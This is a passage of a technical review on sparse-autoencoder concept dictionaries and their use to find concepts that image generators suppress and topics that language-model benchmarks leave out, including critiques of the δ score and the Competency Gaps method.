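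The archetypal sparse autoencoder (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025, *Archetypal SAE*) is meant to reduce this instability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In matrix form, $D = WA$, where the rows of $A$ are real activations, the rows of $W$ are the weights and the rows of $D$ are the directions. For example, weighting the data points (2, 0) and (0, 4) by 0.25 and 0.75 gives (0.5, 3). The direction (−1, 6) is excluded because it would need a negative weight. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn directions far from any real data, so its directions can vary more between runs.

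The full calculation is impractical with hundreds of millions of data points. Fel and colleagues therefore group the data into 32,000 clusters, use the cluster centers $C$ in place of $A$, and allow a small deviation $\Lambda$ from the averages:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert^2 \le \delta$$

They tested this relaxed version on DINOv2, a vision network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. They measured stability by finding the best possible matching between the entries of two runs, then averaging the cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

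| Autoencoder | Variation explained by the reconstruction | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Older version with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Top-k | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Stability rose sharply, and accuracy barely fell. Some of the gain may come from the starting point, since the published pseudocode begins with the cluster centers instead of random directions. The archetypal versions also did better on collages of known objects, where the best single feature for each object detected it with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for top-k. The dictionaries in that test had as many entries as there were objects, a number nobody knows for real pictures. Bohacek and colleagues used the relaxed version for their 32,000-concept study of image generators, but a stable dictionary can still leave out the same concepts every time.

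Instability may also be less serious than it looks from the raw percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their dictionaries were smaller than the one for Llama, and they compared only decoder directions, which partly explains the higher figure. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, these features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same information in different ways.

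This is reassuring for someone studying how GPT-2 works, but less so for someone measuring coverage. A coverage percentage weights every entry equally, however little the entry contributes to the model's predictions. The unstable features were also active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), and rare concepts are often the target of a search for blind spots.

### Giving the features names

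A learned feature is only a direction, so it needs a text label before anyone can interpret a gap. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure. A program collects texts that activate the feature, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. Another language model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the label's score.

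Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open tool for labeling features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used it on 540 features for about $50, of which $45 was spent on checking the labels.

A label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it fitted all the activating examples, but it also fitted many sentences that did not activate the feature. A tester using this label might conclude that a benchmark lacks "stop" even though the word appears in it many times.

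Labels can also fail in settings where nobody has checked them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took features of Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing a meaning and that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to activate on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on reworded English, and on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin script. Karne cautions that choosing features by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between languages. This doesn't affect the comparison of scripts, where the wording was identical. A coverage count could therefore wrongly show that a Serbian benchmark lacks a concept.

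Different features may also share a label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. The features came from many layers of two models, so some repetition is natural. A tester using one dictionary from one layer would see less repetition, but ten features labeled "she" did come from a single layer and component. If tests activated only nine of them, a report could list "she" as both covered and missing.

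### Absorbed, split and bundled concepts

Even an accurate label can have exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B that activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" activated instead, an effect the researchers call *absorption*. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the specific feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

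Absorption happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few active features. It could represent "short" with two features, "starts with S" and "short". But if it adds the S direction to the "short" feature, it can leave "starts with S" off and reconstruct the input equally well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

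They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. *DECODE* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each looks sensible by itself. In a coverage count, a benchmark whose only S-word was "short" would seem to contain no words beginning with S.

*Splitting* is easier to recognize. In another Gemma autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase l. Both are meaningful, but splitting changes the coverage percentage. Suppose a dictionary has ten concepts and the tests cover all except "mathematics", so coverage is 90%. If a larger dictionary replaces "mathematics" with "algebra", "geometry" and "calculus", the same tests cover 9 of 12 concepts, or 75%.

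Large dictionaries may also *bundle* concepts that occur together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six entries for them, and a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine entries, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Three test pictures showing a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle would cover all six entries of the small dictionary (100%) but only three of the nine in the large one (33%). Both figures are correct, the first for properties and the second for combinations, but nobody chose which of these the dictionary would count.

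Leask and colleagues found real examples by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A smaller dictionary avoids some bundling but misses more. When Leask and colleagues added certain features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, the reconstruction improved, so the smaller one lacked that information. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), an entry in a dictionary that is too small may also mix several related concepts. Without further assumptions, an autoencoder of any size can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in its data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

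### How much of the true list does an autoencoder recover?

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real network, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic experiment, some directions occurred in about one example in 16 and others in one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the top-k type recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.

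This is a problem for anyone looking for blind spots among rare concepts. The top-k type did recover 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. Real activations may differ from random directions in ways that make recovery easier or harder.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how well automatic labels predicted activations (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right concepts. The results don't show that trained features are meaningless, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn.

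More training data helps only in some respects. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens with dictionaries trained on fewer in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good as those of the 500-million-token version. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

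Other evidence favors learned features. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification tasks for things they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as sentiment, and looked for the best single feature for each. On GPT-2, these features predicted the answers substantially better than the model's raw activation values did. For this purpose, learned features improve on single neurons, even if they are not a complete list.

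### What each kind of list overlooks

| | Hand-written | From captions | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tends to miss | Things nobody thought of | Things caption writers don't mention | Rare concepts, and those the underlying network represents poorly |
| Meaning of an entry | Clear from the start | Usually clear, but words can be ambiguous | Worked out afterwards, sometimes wrongly |
| What can change the percentage | The level of detail people choose | The choice of captions | The seed, the training data and the dictionary size |

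Learned dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that a tester would be unlikely to list. For example, Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 for the shadows of dogs, for the edges of petals, and for barbers but not their customers.

A learned dictionary's blind spots depend on which network supplies the activations. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis will miss concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly. But DINOv2 is separate from the image generators they tested, so their dictionary can contain a concept that a generator never learned to draw. Like neuron coverage, a dictionary learned from the tested model's own activations, as is common for language models, can miss concepts the model never learned.

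A hand-written list can include such a concept, but the tester still needs a way to detect it. A learned feature may not be the best detector for concepts that people can name. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, no autoencoder feature did as well as a simple classifier trained on labeled examples. It therefore makes sense to list the concepts that matter for the task, build detectors for them, and use a learned dictionary to look for others.

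Comparisons between models or benchmarks need to use the same dictionary, or the percentages will reflect differences between the concept lists. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether individual features are reproducible. A gap that appears across several sizes and seeds is less likely to be an artifact of one dictionary.

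## Comparing concepts in real and generated images

An analyst can use a concept dictionary to measure how strongly each concept appears in real pictures and in a model's pictures, then look for large differences. Bohacek and colleagues did this for four image generators. Most earlier methods instead compare two collections of pictures as wholes.

### Scores for whole collections

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image classifier called Inception converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features. FID uses only the means and covariances of these features. If the generated pictures have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$, and the real ones have $m_w$ and $C_w$, then

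$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Suppose FID is computed from a single feature that is 1 for pictures with a bird feeder and 0 for all others, and 1% of real pictures have one. A model that never generates bird feeders gets an FID of about 0.01. If the feature marks trees instead, and trees appear in 50% of real pictures and 60% of the model's, the FID is again about 0.01. A rare concept can therefore disappear completely and affect the score no more than a moderate excess of a common one. Inception's actual features don't correspond as neatly to objects, and FID combines all of them into one number.

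*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that one number can't distinguish between different kinds of failure, and proposed two. Precision is low if many generated pictures look unlike real ones, and recall is low if the model leaves out part of the variety in real pictures. The experiments supported a common belief about two older types of generator, that variational autoencoders make poorer pictures than generative adversarial networks (GANs), but GANs are more likely to leave out whole kinds of content.

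A later version, from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), treats each picture as a point and draws a ball around it that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same collection. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside a real picture's ball. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside a generated picture's ball.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) objected that outliers distort these scores and that they miss some omissions. It proposed *density* and *coverage*, which use only the balls around real pictures. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the formulas for all four measures. Density counts how many real pictures' balls each generated picture falls into, takes the average and divides it by $k$. Coverage is

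$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture}}{\text{all real pictures}}$$

An outlier can distort either recall or coverage. In a small example, four real pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and only the one at 10 has a bird feeder. Three generated pictures lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.4, and $k$ is 1. Recall is 75%, because no generated picture's ball reaches 10. But if the model also produces one strange picture at 20, that picture's ball stretches from 2.4 to 37.6, and recall rises to 100%.

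Coverage is 100% even without the strange picture. The bird feeder picture is 8 away from its nearest real neighbour, so the ball around it runs from 2 to 18 and contains the generated picture at 2.4. Pictures of rare things are likely to be isolated like this, so coverage may not be a reliable measure for rare concepts.

Later papers found more problems with density and coverage. In an artificial test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the generated samples became steadily more varied, and coverage then fell to 0. Density was unreliable with 10,000 samples or fewer. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes more robust versions of both.

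Even a perfect version would not identify the missing concept. An analyst could collect the real pictures that no generated picture covers and look for something they have in common, but would have to work out the concepts by hand.

### Counting objects in GAN pictures

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) came closer to identifying what was missing by comparing the area that each class of object occupied in real and generated pictures. It measured these areas with a segmentation network, which assigns each part of a picture to a class. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated pictures in which people, cars and fences took up less area than in the training pictures.

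*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the Fréchet segmentation distance, which summarizes differences between real and generated images. It resembles FID but uses the areas of object classes instead of Inception's features, so an analyst can trace a high score to particular objects.

A smaller area could mean fewer people or just smaller ones, so Bau and colleagues also searched for the closest picture the GAN could produce to individual real photographs. One reconstruction left out a person who was in the original, and another left out a fence. According to the survey, GANs tended to omit such objects entirely instead of drawing them badly.

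The reconstructions are useful evidence because they test whether the generator draws the object in a specific image. But the method can find omissions only of classes that the segmentation network recognizes, which would not normally include blank paper or the shadow under a dog.

### How δ(k) works

Bohacek and colleagues replaced the object classes with a learned dictionary. They randomly sampled 10,000 captioned images from a filtered release of LAION and had each model generate one image per caption.

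DINOv2 converts the real picture and its generated counterpart into 261 lists of numbers each, called tokens, most of which describe one small patch of the image. The dictionary describes each token with at most five of its 32,000 concepts. It learned these concepts from ImageNet, according to the released dictionary's Hugging Face page, *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k*, so it may poorly represent content that is common in LAION but rare in ImageNet.

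Let $\bar{\xi}_k$ be the average activation of concept $k$ over the real pictures and $\bar{\xi}'_k$ its average over the generated ones. The score is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\bar{\xi}'_k - \bar{\xi}_k\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept *suppressed* if its score is below 0.1 and *exaggerated* if it is above 0.9.

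The following averages are invented:

| Concept | Real average | Generated average | Difference | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 7 | −3 | 0.05 | Suppressed |
| Bird feeder | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 | Suppressed |
| Sundial | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 | Neither |
| Palm tree | 1 | 4 | +3 | 0.95 | Exaggerated |

The formula for δ uses the absolute size of the drop, not the proportion. It therefore flags the trees, whose average fell by less than a third, but not the sundials, which have disappeared completely.

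For δ to be below 0.1, $1 + e^{-u}$ must be more than 10, so the difference $u$ must be below $-\ln 9$, or about −2.2. Activations can't be negative, so a concept's generated average can fall below its real average by at most the real average itself. If the real average is less than about 2.2, the concept can never count as suppressed, even if the model never draws it. It could still count as exaggerated, because the generated average can exceed the real one by any amount.

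### Are the cut-offs too strict for rare concepts?

An average of 2.2 may be high for a typical concept. With 261 tokens and five concepts per token, a picture can activate at most 1,305 of the 32,000 concepts, or about 4%, so the average concept can be active in at most about 4% of pictures. To reach an overall average of 2.2, its activation in those pictures would have to average at least about 54. If a picture's score is an average over tokens, the activations on individual tokens would have to be far higher still.

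In an appendix, Bohacek and colleagues write that most values of δ are close to zero and a few are as high as 10. But δ as they define it is never above 1, so they probably mean differences before the sigmoid. In that case, the 0.1 cut-off would flag only a few concepts and could miss many that had disappeared.

The appendix also mentions a temperature $T$, which normally divides the difference before the sigmoid. For the main comparison, $T$ is 0.8, which lowers the required drop from 2.2 to about 1.76. For the analysis of rare concepts, $T$ is 0.4, which lowers the required drop to 0.88. The same δ can therefore correspond to different drops in the two analyses.

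The paper calls this step "normalization" but doesn't explain whether it first puts the activations on a common scale. If the code divides each concept's activations by their usual size, for instance, the limit for rare concepts could disappear. Anyone who reuses the method should check the code before relying on the cut-offs.

Ranking concepts by δ avoids part of the problem. Bohacek and colleagues prove that it gives the same order as ranking by the difference in averages, so neither the sigmoid nor a fixed temperature affects the order. But the ranking still favours concepts with high activations. In the invented example, trees would come first among the suppressed concepts and sundials last. Dividing the generated average by the real one would reverse this order, with ratios of 0 for sundials, 0.17 for bird feeders and 0.7 for trees. These ratios are unreliable when the real average is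 very small, so they would need a minimum number of real examples.

An average also combines how often a concept appears with how strongly it appears. If a concept has an activation of 30 in 10% of real pictures and 10 in 30% of generated ones, both averages are 3 and δ is 0.5. This is a perfect score, even though the concept appears in generated pictures three times as often as it appears in real ones. Reporting the share of pictures in which each concept is active would reveal the difference.

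### Two formulas with opposite signs

The paper gives a second expression for δ and presents it as equal to the first:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{p_k(\text{generated})}{p_k(\text{real}) + p_k(\text{generated})}, \qquad p_k(D) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{x \in D} \xi_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $p_k(D)$ is meant to express how probable the concept is in a collection $D$, but the minus sign makes it decrease as the activation increases. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the sigmoid of the real total minus the generated total, which is the wrong way round. For the bird feeders, using averages, this gives 0.92 instead of 0.08, so a suppressed concept would appear exaggerated.

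The confusion probably comes from the paper's use of the word "energy" for the activations. In the physics-inspired models behind this notation, high energy means low probability, whereas a high activation in a dictionary means that the concept is clearly present. An appendix on sampling error also uses the reversed sign, while an appendix on ranking uses the original sign.

The second expression also sums activations instead of averaging them. With 10,000 pictures, an average difference of 0.001 becomes a total difference of 10, which puts δ within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. Almost every concept would count as suppressed or exaggerated. The cut-offs and examples make sense only with the first expression, so that is the one to use. The error matters more for the claim that δ is a ratio of probabilities than for the results.

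### Results for the four models

The four generators date from 2022 and 2023, so these results can't show what a 2026 generator leaves out.

| Model | Skewness | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a negative value here means the longer tail is on the side of suppression. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the models tend to leave concepts out. The consistently negative values support this, but skewness can be negative even if most concepts increase slightly and a few fall a lot. The number of concepts beyond each cut-off would be easier to interpret, and the paper doesn't include it. Bohacek and colleagues also suggest that PixArt suppresses more because its scores are more spread out,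 but a wider spread could equally come from exaggeration.

The correlations compare scores across all 32,000 concepts. The two versions of Stable Diffusion have very similar strengths and weaknesses, which the other two models share only partly. Since all four were trained on LAION-5B or parts of it, Bohacek and colleagues attribute the shared blind spots to the data and the remaining ones to differences between the models.

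That is a reasonable first guess, but some of the correlation arises simply because the calculation subtracts the same real averages from both models' averages. If bird feeders happen to be unusually common in the 10,000 real pictures, both models can seem to suppress them. Comparing each model with a different half of the real pictures would reduce this effect.

The settings differed too. Kandinsky took 100 steps per picture and the others 50, and it followed the prompt less strictly. All the pictures were 512 pixels wide, although the PixArt version used was built for 1,024. Some of PixArt's unusual scores may therefore reflect the image size.

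Suppressed concepts form clusters on a two-dimensional map that places similar concepts near each other. This suggests that related concepts tend to be suppressed together, although such maps can make groups look more distinct than they are.

All four models fail to reproduce the white areas of documents. Kandinsky also suppresses bird feeders, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 suppresses shiny DVDs. The exaggerated concepts include palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals. The researchers looked for a concept that only one model exaggerated and found no clear case.

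δ mixes frequency with strength, so the result for shadows may mean that the models draw them too dark, not that they draw too many. In the published examples, the generated shadows are almost solid black, while those in the real pictures are subtler and more varied.

People named these concepts after looking at the pictures and regions that activated them most. The researchers also tried to automate the naming with GPT-4o. When they gave it a picture with a heatmap over the wooden background, it described a ring in the foreground. It recognized the wood only after they hid the less relevant parts of the picture.

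Some concepts may not have a simple name. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which also examined about 32,000 concepts in DINOv2, found some that activate everywhere except on a particular object. A low score for one of these would not mean an object was missing. Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most concepts in the vision models they studied vary in several ways at once, as a tree can vary in size, species and season. One dictionary entry may capture only part of that variation, so an entry that seems to mean "tree" could score low because the generative model produces too few bare trees.

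### Rare concepts and unusual combinations

To see how rarity relates to mismatches, Bohacek and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 real images activated each concept. The mismatches were especially large for rare concepts that were suppressed. Sampling may explain part of this link, because averages for rare concepts are less reliable.

The large errors on rare concepts are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Suppose a concept is active in 100 of the 10,000 pictures. Even at the lower temperature of 0.4, its activation in those pictures would have to average about 88 for δ to fall below 0.1 when the concept disappears. This suggests that either the activations are very high or the formula leaves out some rescaling, which is another reason to check the code.

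An appendix examines which concepts occur together. For each pair of concepts, the researchers multiplied the two activations in every picture and added up the results. A picture with activations of 2 for "palm tree" and 3 for "beach" would add 6 to that pair's total. The generated pictures had about as many active pairs as the real ones, but many of the pairs were different. Both sets had a few strong pairs and many weak ones, but their main groups of concepts that occur together matched only partly.

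Bohacek and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may explain why models have trouble with scenes of several objects. But 32,000 concepts form about 512 million pairs, so two random sets of 10,000 real pictures would also differ in many of their pairs. The study doesn't compare two such sets, so it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

### When a close match is a copy

The method can also compare one real picture with its generated counterpart. Each has a list of 32,000 activations, $\xi(x)$ for the real one and $\xi(x')$ for the generated one, and the distance between them is

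$$\lVert \xi(x') - \xi(x) \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(\xi_k(x') - \xi_k(x)\big)^2}$$

When Bohacek and colleagues looked at the pictures with the smallest distances, they found repeated templates, such as the same outlines of clothing and the same arrangements of objects. They concluded that the model was probably copying patterns it had seen many times in training, so the smallest distances may not mark its best work.

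Copying is plausible because the real pictures come from the same source as the training data, so a model may have trained on the same picture its output is compared with. A model that memorized everything would get a perfect δ of 0.5 for every concept, even if it couldn't draw any of them in a new setting. To avoid this, a tester needs real pictures that were not in the training data, which are hard to identify if the developer doesn't publish that data.

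The largest distances are also ambiguous. Some came from vague or inaccurate captions, so the model lacked information about what the real picture contained. In other cases, the caption clearly described the concept and the model still left it out. Only these cases are good evidence of a blind spot, and someone has to read the captions to identify them.

### The effect of preference training

Developers often train a finished model further on people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of outputs, making the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained with DPO. The distances between real and generated pictures had a smaller median with DPO and varied less. The researchers take this as a sign that DPO brings the model's concepts closer to those in real data.

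A smaller distance can also result from a loss of variety. Suppose there are 100 concepts, each with an activation of 0 in half of the real pictures and 10 in the other half, independently of the others. One model's activations vary in the same way but match those of the real counterparts only by chance, so each is wrong by 10 half the time, and the typical distance is about 71. Another model gives every concept an activation of 5 in every picture. Its distance is always 50, so it looks closer and more consistent, even though its pictures all have the same activations.

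The DPO result therefore doesn't rule out the loss of diversity that Bohacek and colleagues expected based on earlier research. The distance also doesn't show whether a concept went up or down. Calculating δ for each concept with and without DPO would show which blind spots shrank and which grew.

### Can the models really not produce these concepts?

The section that reports the skewness figures is titled "Generative Image Models Cannot Produce Unseen Concepts", but the experiment can't show this. An unseen concept is one absent from the training data, and the concepts in this comparison come from real LAION images. The study therefore tests how well models reproduce things that are mostly in their training data. To test unseen concepts, an experimenter would need to remove a concept from the training set and check whether the model can still draw it.

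The word "cannot" is also too strong for a comparison with one generated picture per caption. A low δ shows that a concept is weaker in the model's output for these captions and settings, but the concept might appear with a different prompt.

Bohacek and colleagues tested two concepts more directly. ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts about each, and the models made five pictures per prompt, or 250 per concept. The researchers ranked the pictures with the dictionary and then looked at every one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a bird feeder, but Kandinsky generally failed to, though it sometimes drew a holder or a string. Kandinsky could draw shiny DVDs, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew parts such as a round hole but generally not the whole disc.

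This is the study's best evidence that δ finds real weaknesses, because the score correctly predicted which model would fail on each concept. But the researchers tested only two concepts and reported examples instead of success rates. Testing concepts nearer the middle of the scale would also help show how often δ misses a failure.

A model may have learned a concept even if 250 prompts fail to produce it. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, by Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, describes how changing a model's internal activations can produce concepts that prompts may not reach. Bohacek and colleagues treated the generators as black boxes, so their results don't distinguish a concept the model never learned from one the prompts failed to trigger.

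### Newer generators

The abstract of the version that Bohacek and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference lists the same four models. The method can be used on other models too, because it needs only captions, real pictures and the model's output. However, the choice of real pictures is harder to justify for a commercial generator. LAION is a natural comparison for models that learned from it, but a company may have trained its model on a different mix of pictures, or may deliberately favour an attractive style. A high score for wooden backgrounds would then show that the model's output differs from LAION, which doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to learn from its training data.

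Other work from 2026 gives some reason to think the problem hasn't gone away. In *RAIGen*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that image generators amplify imbalances in their training data, and they search for rare attributes without a preset list. In the benchmark paper *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Frolov (2026) reports that newer image generators make progressively worse training data for other models. Less varied images could be one cause, but usefulness for training depends on other things too. A more direct test would be to run the LAION captions through a current generator and calculate δ with the same dictionary.

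## Separating gaps in language models from gaps in their benchmarks

A language model can score well on a benchmark that barely tests some of its weaknesses. A *benchmark gap* is a concept that rarely appears in the tests, and a *model gap* is a concept on which the model scores badly. The Competency Gaps method uses a concept dictionary from a sparse autoencoder to look for both. Bohacek and colleagues published the first version in December 2025, with results for two models, and presented a longer version with five models at ICML 2026.

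### From activations to two scores

The method runs each benchmark question through a language model, and the autoencoder lists the concepts active at each token. For concept $c$ and question $i$, the method adds up the activations and divides by the number of tokens, $|x_i|$:

$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j \text{SAE}(x_{i,j},\, c)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the question's $j$-th token. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long questions from counting more just because they are long. But a concept with an activation of 10 on a single token then gets 0.5 in a question of 20 tokens and 0.05 in one of 200.

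The coverage score compares a concept's total activation in benchmark $b$ with the average total over all $K$ concepts in the dictionary:

$$\chi_{\text{bench}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

A score of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept in that benchmark. The score for a set of benchmarks is the average of the separate scores, counting 0 for any benchmark where the concept never appears.

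The performance score is an average of the model's results, $m_b(i)$, which run from 0 to 1. Questions in which the concept is more active count for more:

$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions:

| Question | Activation of the concept | Model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
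| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.2 |

The model got two of the three questions right, but its score on this concept is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2, because the failure on question 1 counts four times as much as the success on question 2, and question 3 doesn't count at all. If the average concept has a total activation of 4 in this benchmark, this concept's coverage score is 1.0 / 4 = 0.25.

The overall performance score averages only the benchmarks in which the concept is active. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if its overall coverage is below $e^{-5}$ (about 0.0067), and a model gap if its overall performance is below the same threshold. Of the concepts that aren't missing, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented, so a tenth of them will always be underrepresented, however well balanced the benchmarks are.

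A low performance score is more reliable when coverage is high. If a concept is barely active in the tests, its score, good or bad, rests on very little evidence.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The ten benchmarks in the main experiment test facts (Vectara and Natural Questions), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), reasoning (AGIEval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande) and social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs). Of the 45,199 labelled concepts in the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, 314 (about 0.7%) were missing from all ten benchmarks. Individual benchmarks left out far more, with all but one lacking at least 30% of the concepts.

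Most of these absences are harmless. The best-covered concepts included English Premier League football, which a mathematics test does not need to cover. For the longer version, Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark. It marked 4.9% of Llama's dictionary as relevant to WinoGrande, 11.2% to MATH and 34.5% to Vectara. Coverage of the relevant concepts is therefore much more informative than coverage of the whole dictionary. The missing concepts that did seem relevant included "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence", which AGIEval lacked.

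Many of the least-covered concepts concern the assistant's own conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. This may be partly because the main analysis covers only the questions, whereas an assistant usually sets boundaries in its answers. Bohacek and colleagues included the answers when they analyzed conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. Rejecting sexual or otherwise inappropriate requests was still among the worst-covered concepts, so leaving out the answers doesn't fully explain the gap.

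Other gaps look like mistakes in the dictionary. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B autoencoder, the concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included one labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though MATH contains trigonometry problems. The feature probably responds to something narrower than its label. The coverage formula also doesn't account for differences in how strongly features normally activate, so a feature that is always weak can look neglected in every benchmark. Dividing by the feature's average activation in a large collection of ordinary text would help.

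Two results from the longer version are easier to trust because they can be checked without the autoencoder. "Compilation" and "computer security" were among the least-covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that almost never appeared together. One pair, "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another suggested the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions about either. These results show that the method can suggest gaps to check, but not how often its suggestions are wrong.

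High coverage of a concept isn't good evidence that a benchmark tests the corresponding ability. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model to classify whether prompts require qualities such as creativity or technical accuracy. Bohacek and colleagues matched seven of these qualities to groups of concepts and calculated each group's coverage. In BBQ, GSM8K, Social IQA and Vectara, the creativity group had the highest average coverage of the seven, but the language model classified at most 15% of the prompts in any of these benchmarks as requiring creativity. The concepts may have been a poor match for creativity, or they may be active in a prompt without being needed to answer it.

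Coverage can also show that a benchmark has redundant questions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) treats the set of features that a benchmark activates as its fingerprint. A benchmark is redundant if many of its questions activate the same features, and two benchmarks are similar if they activate largely the same features. Comparing features takes much less compute than the direct method of running many models on every benchmark.

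### Where the models score badly

Llama's highest-scoring concepts included "iteration or traversal through sequences in programming" and "assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Its lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. Llama also scored badly on dates, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. It did badly on appeals to intuition too, which Bohacek and colleagues describe as a previously unstudied weakness.

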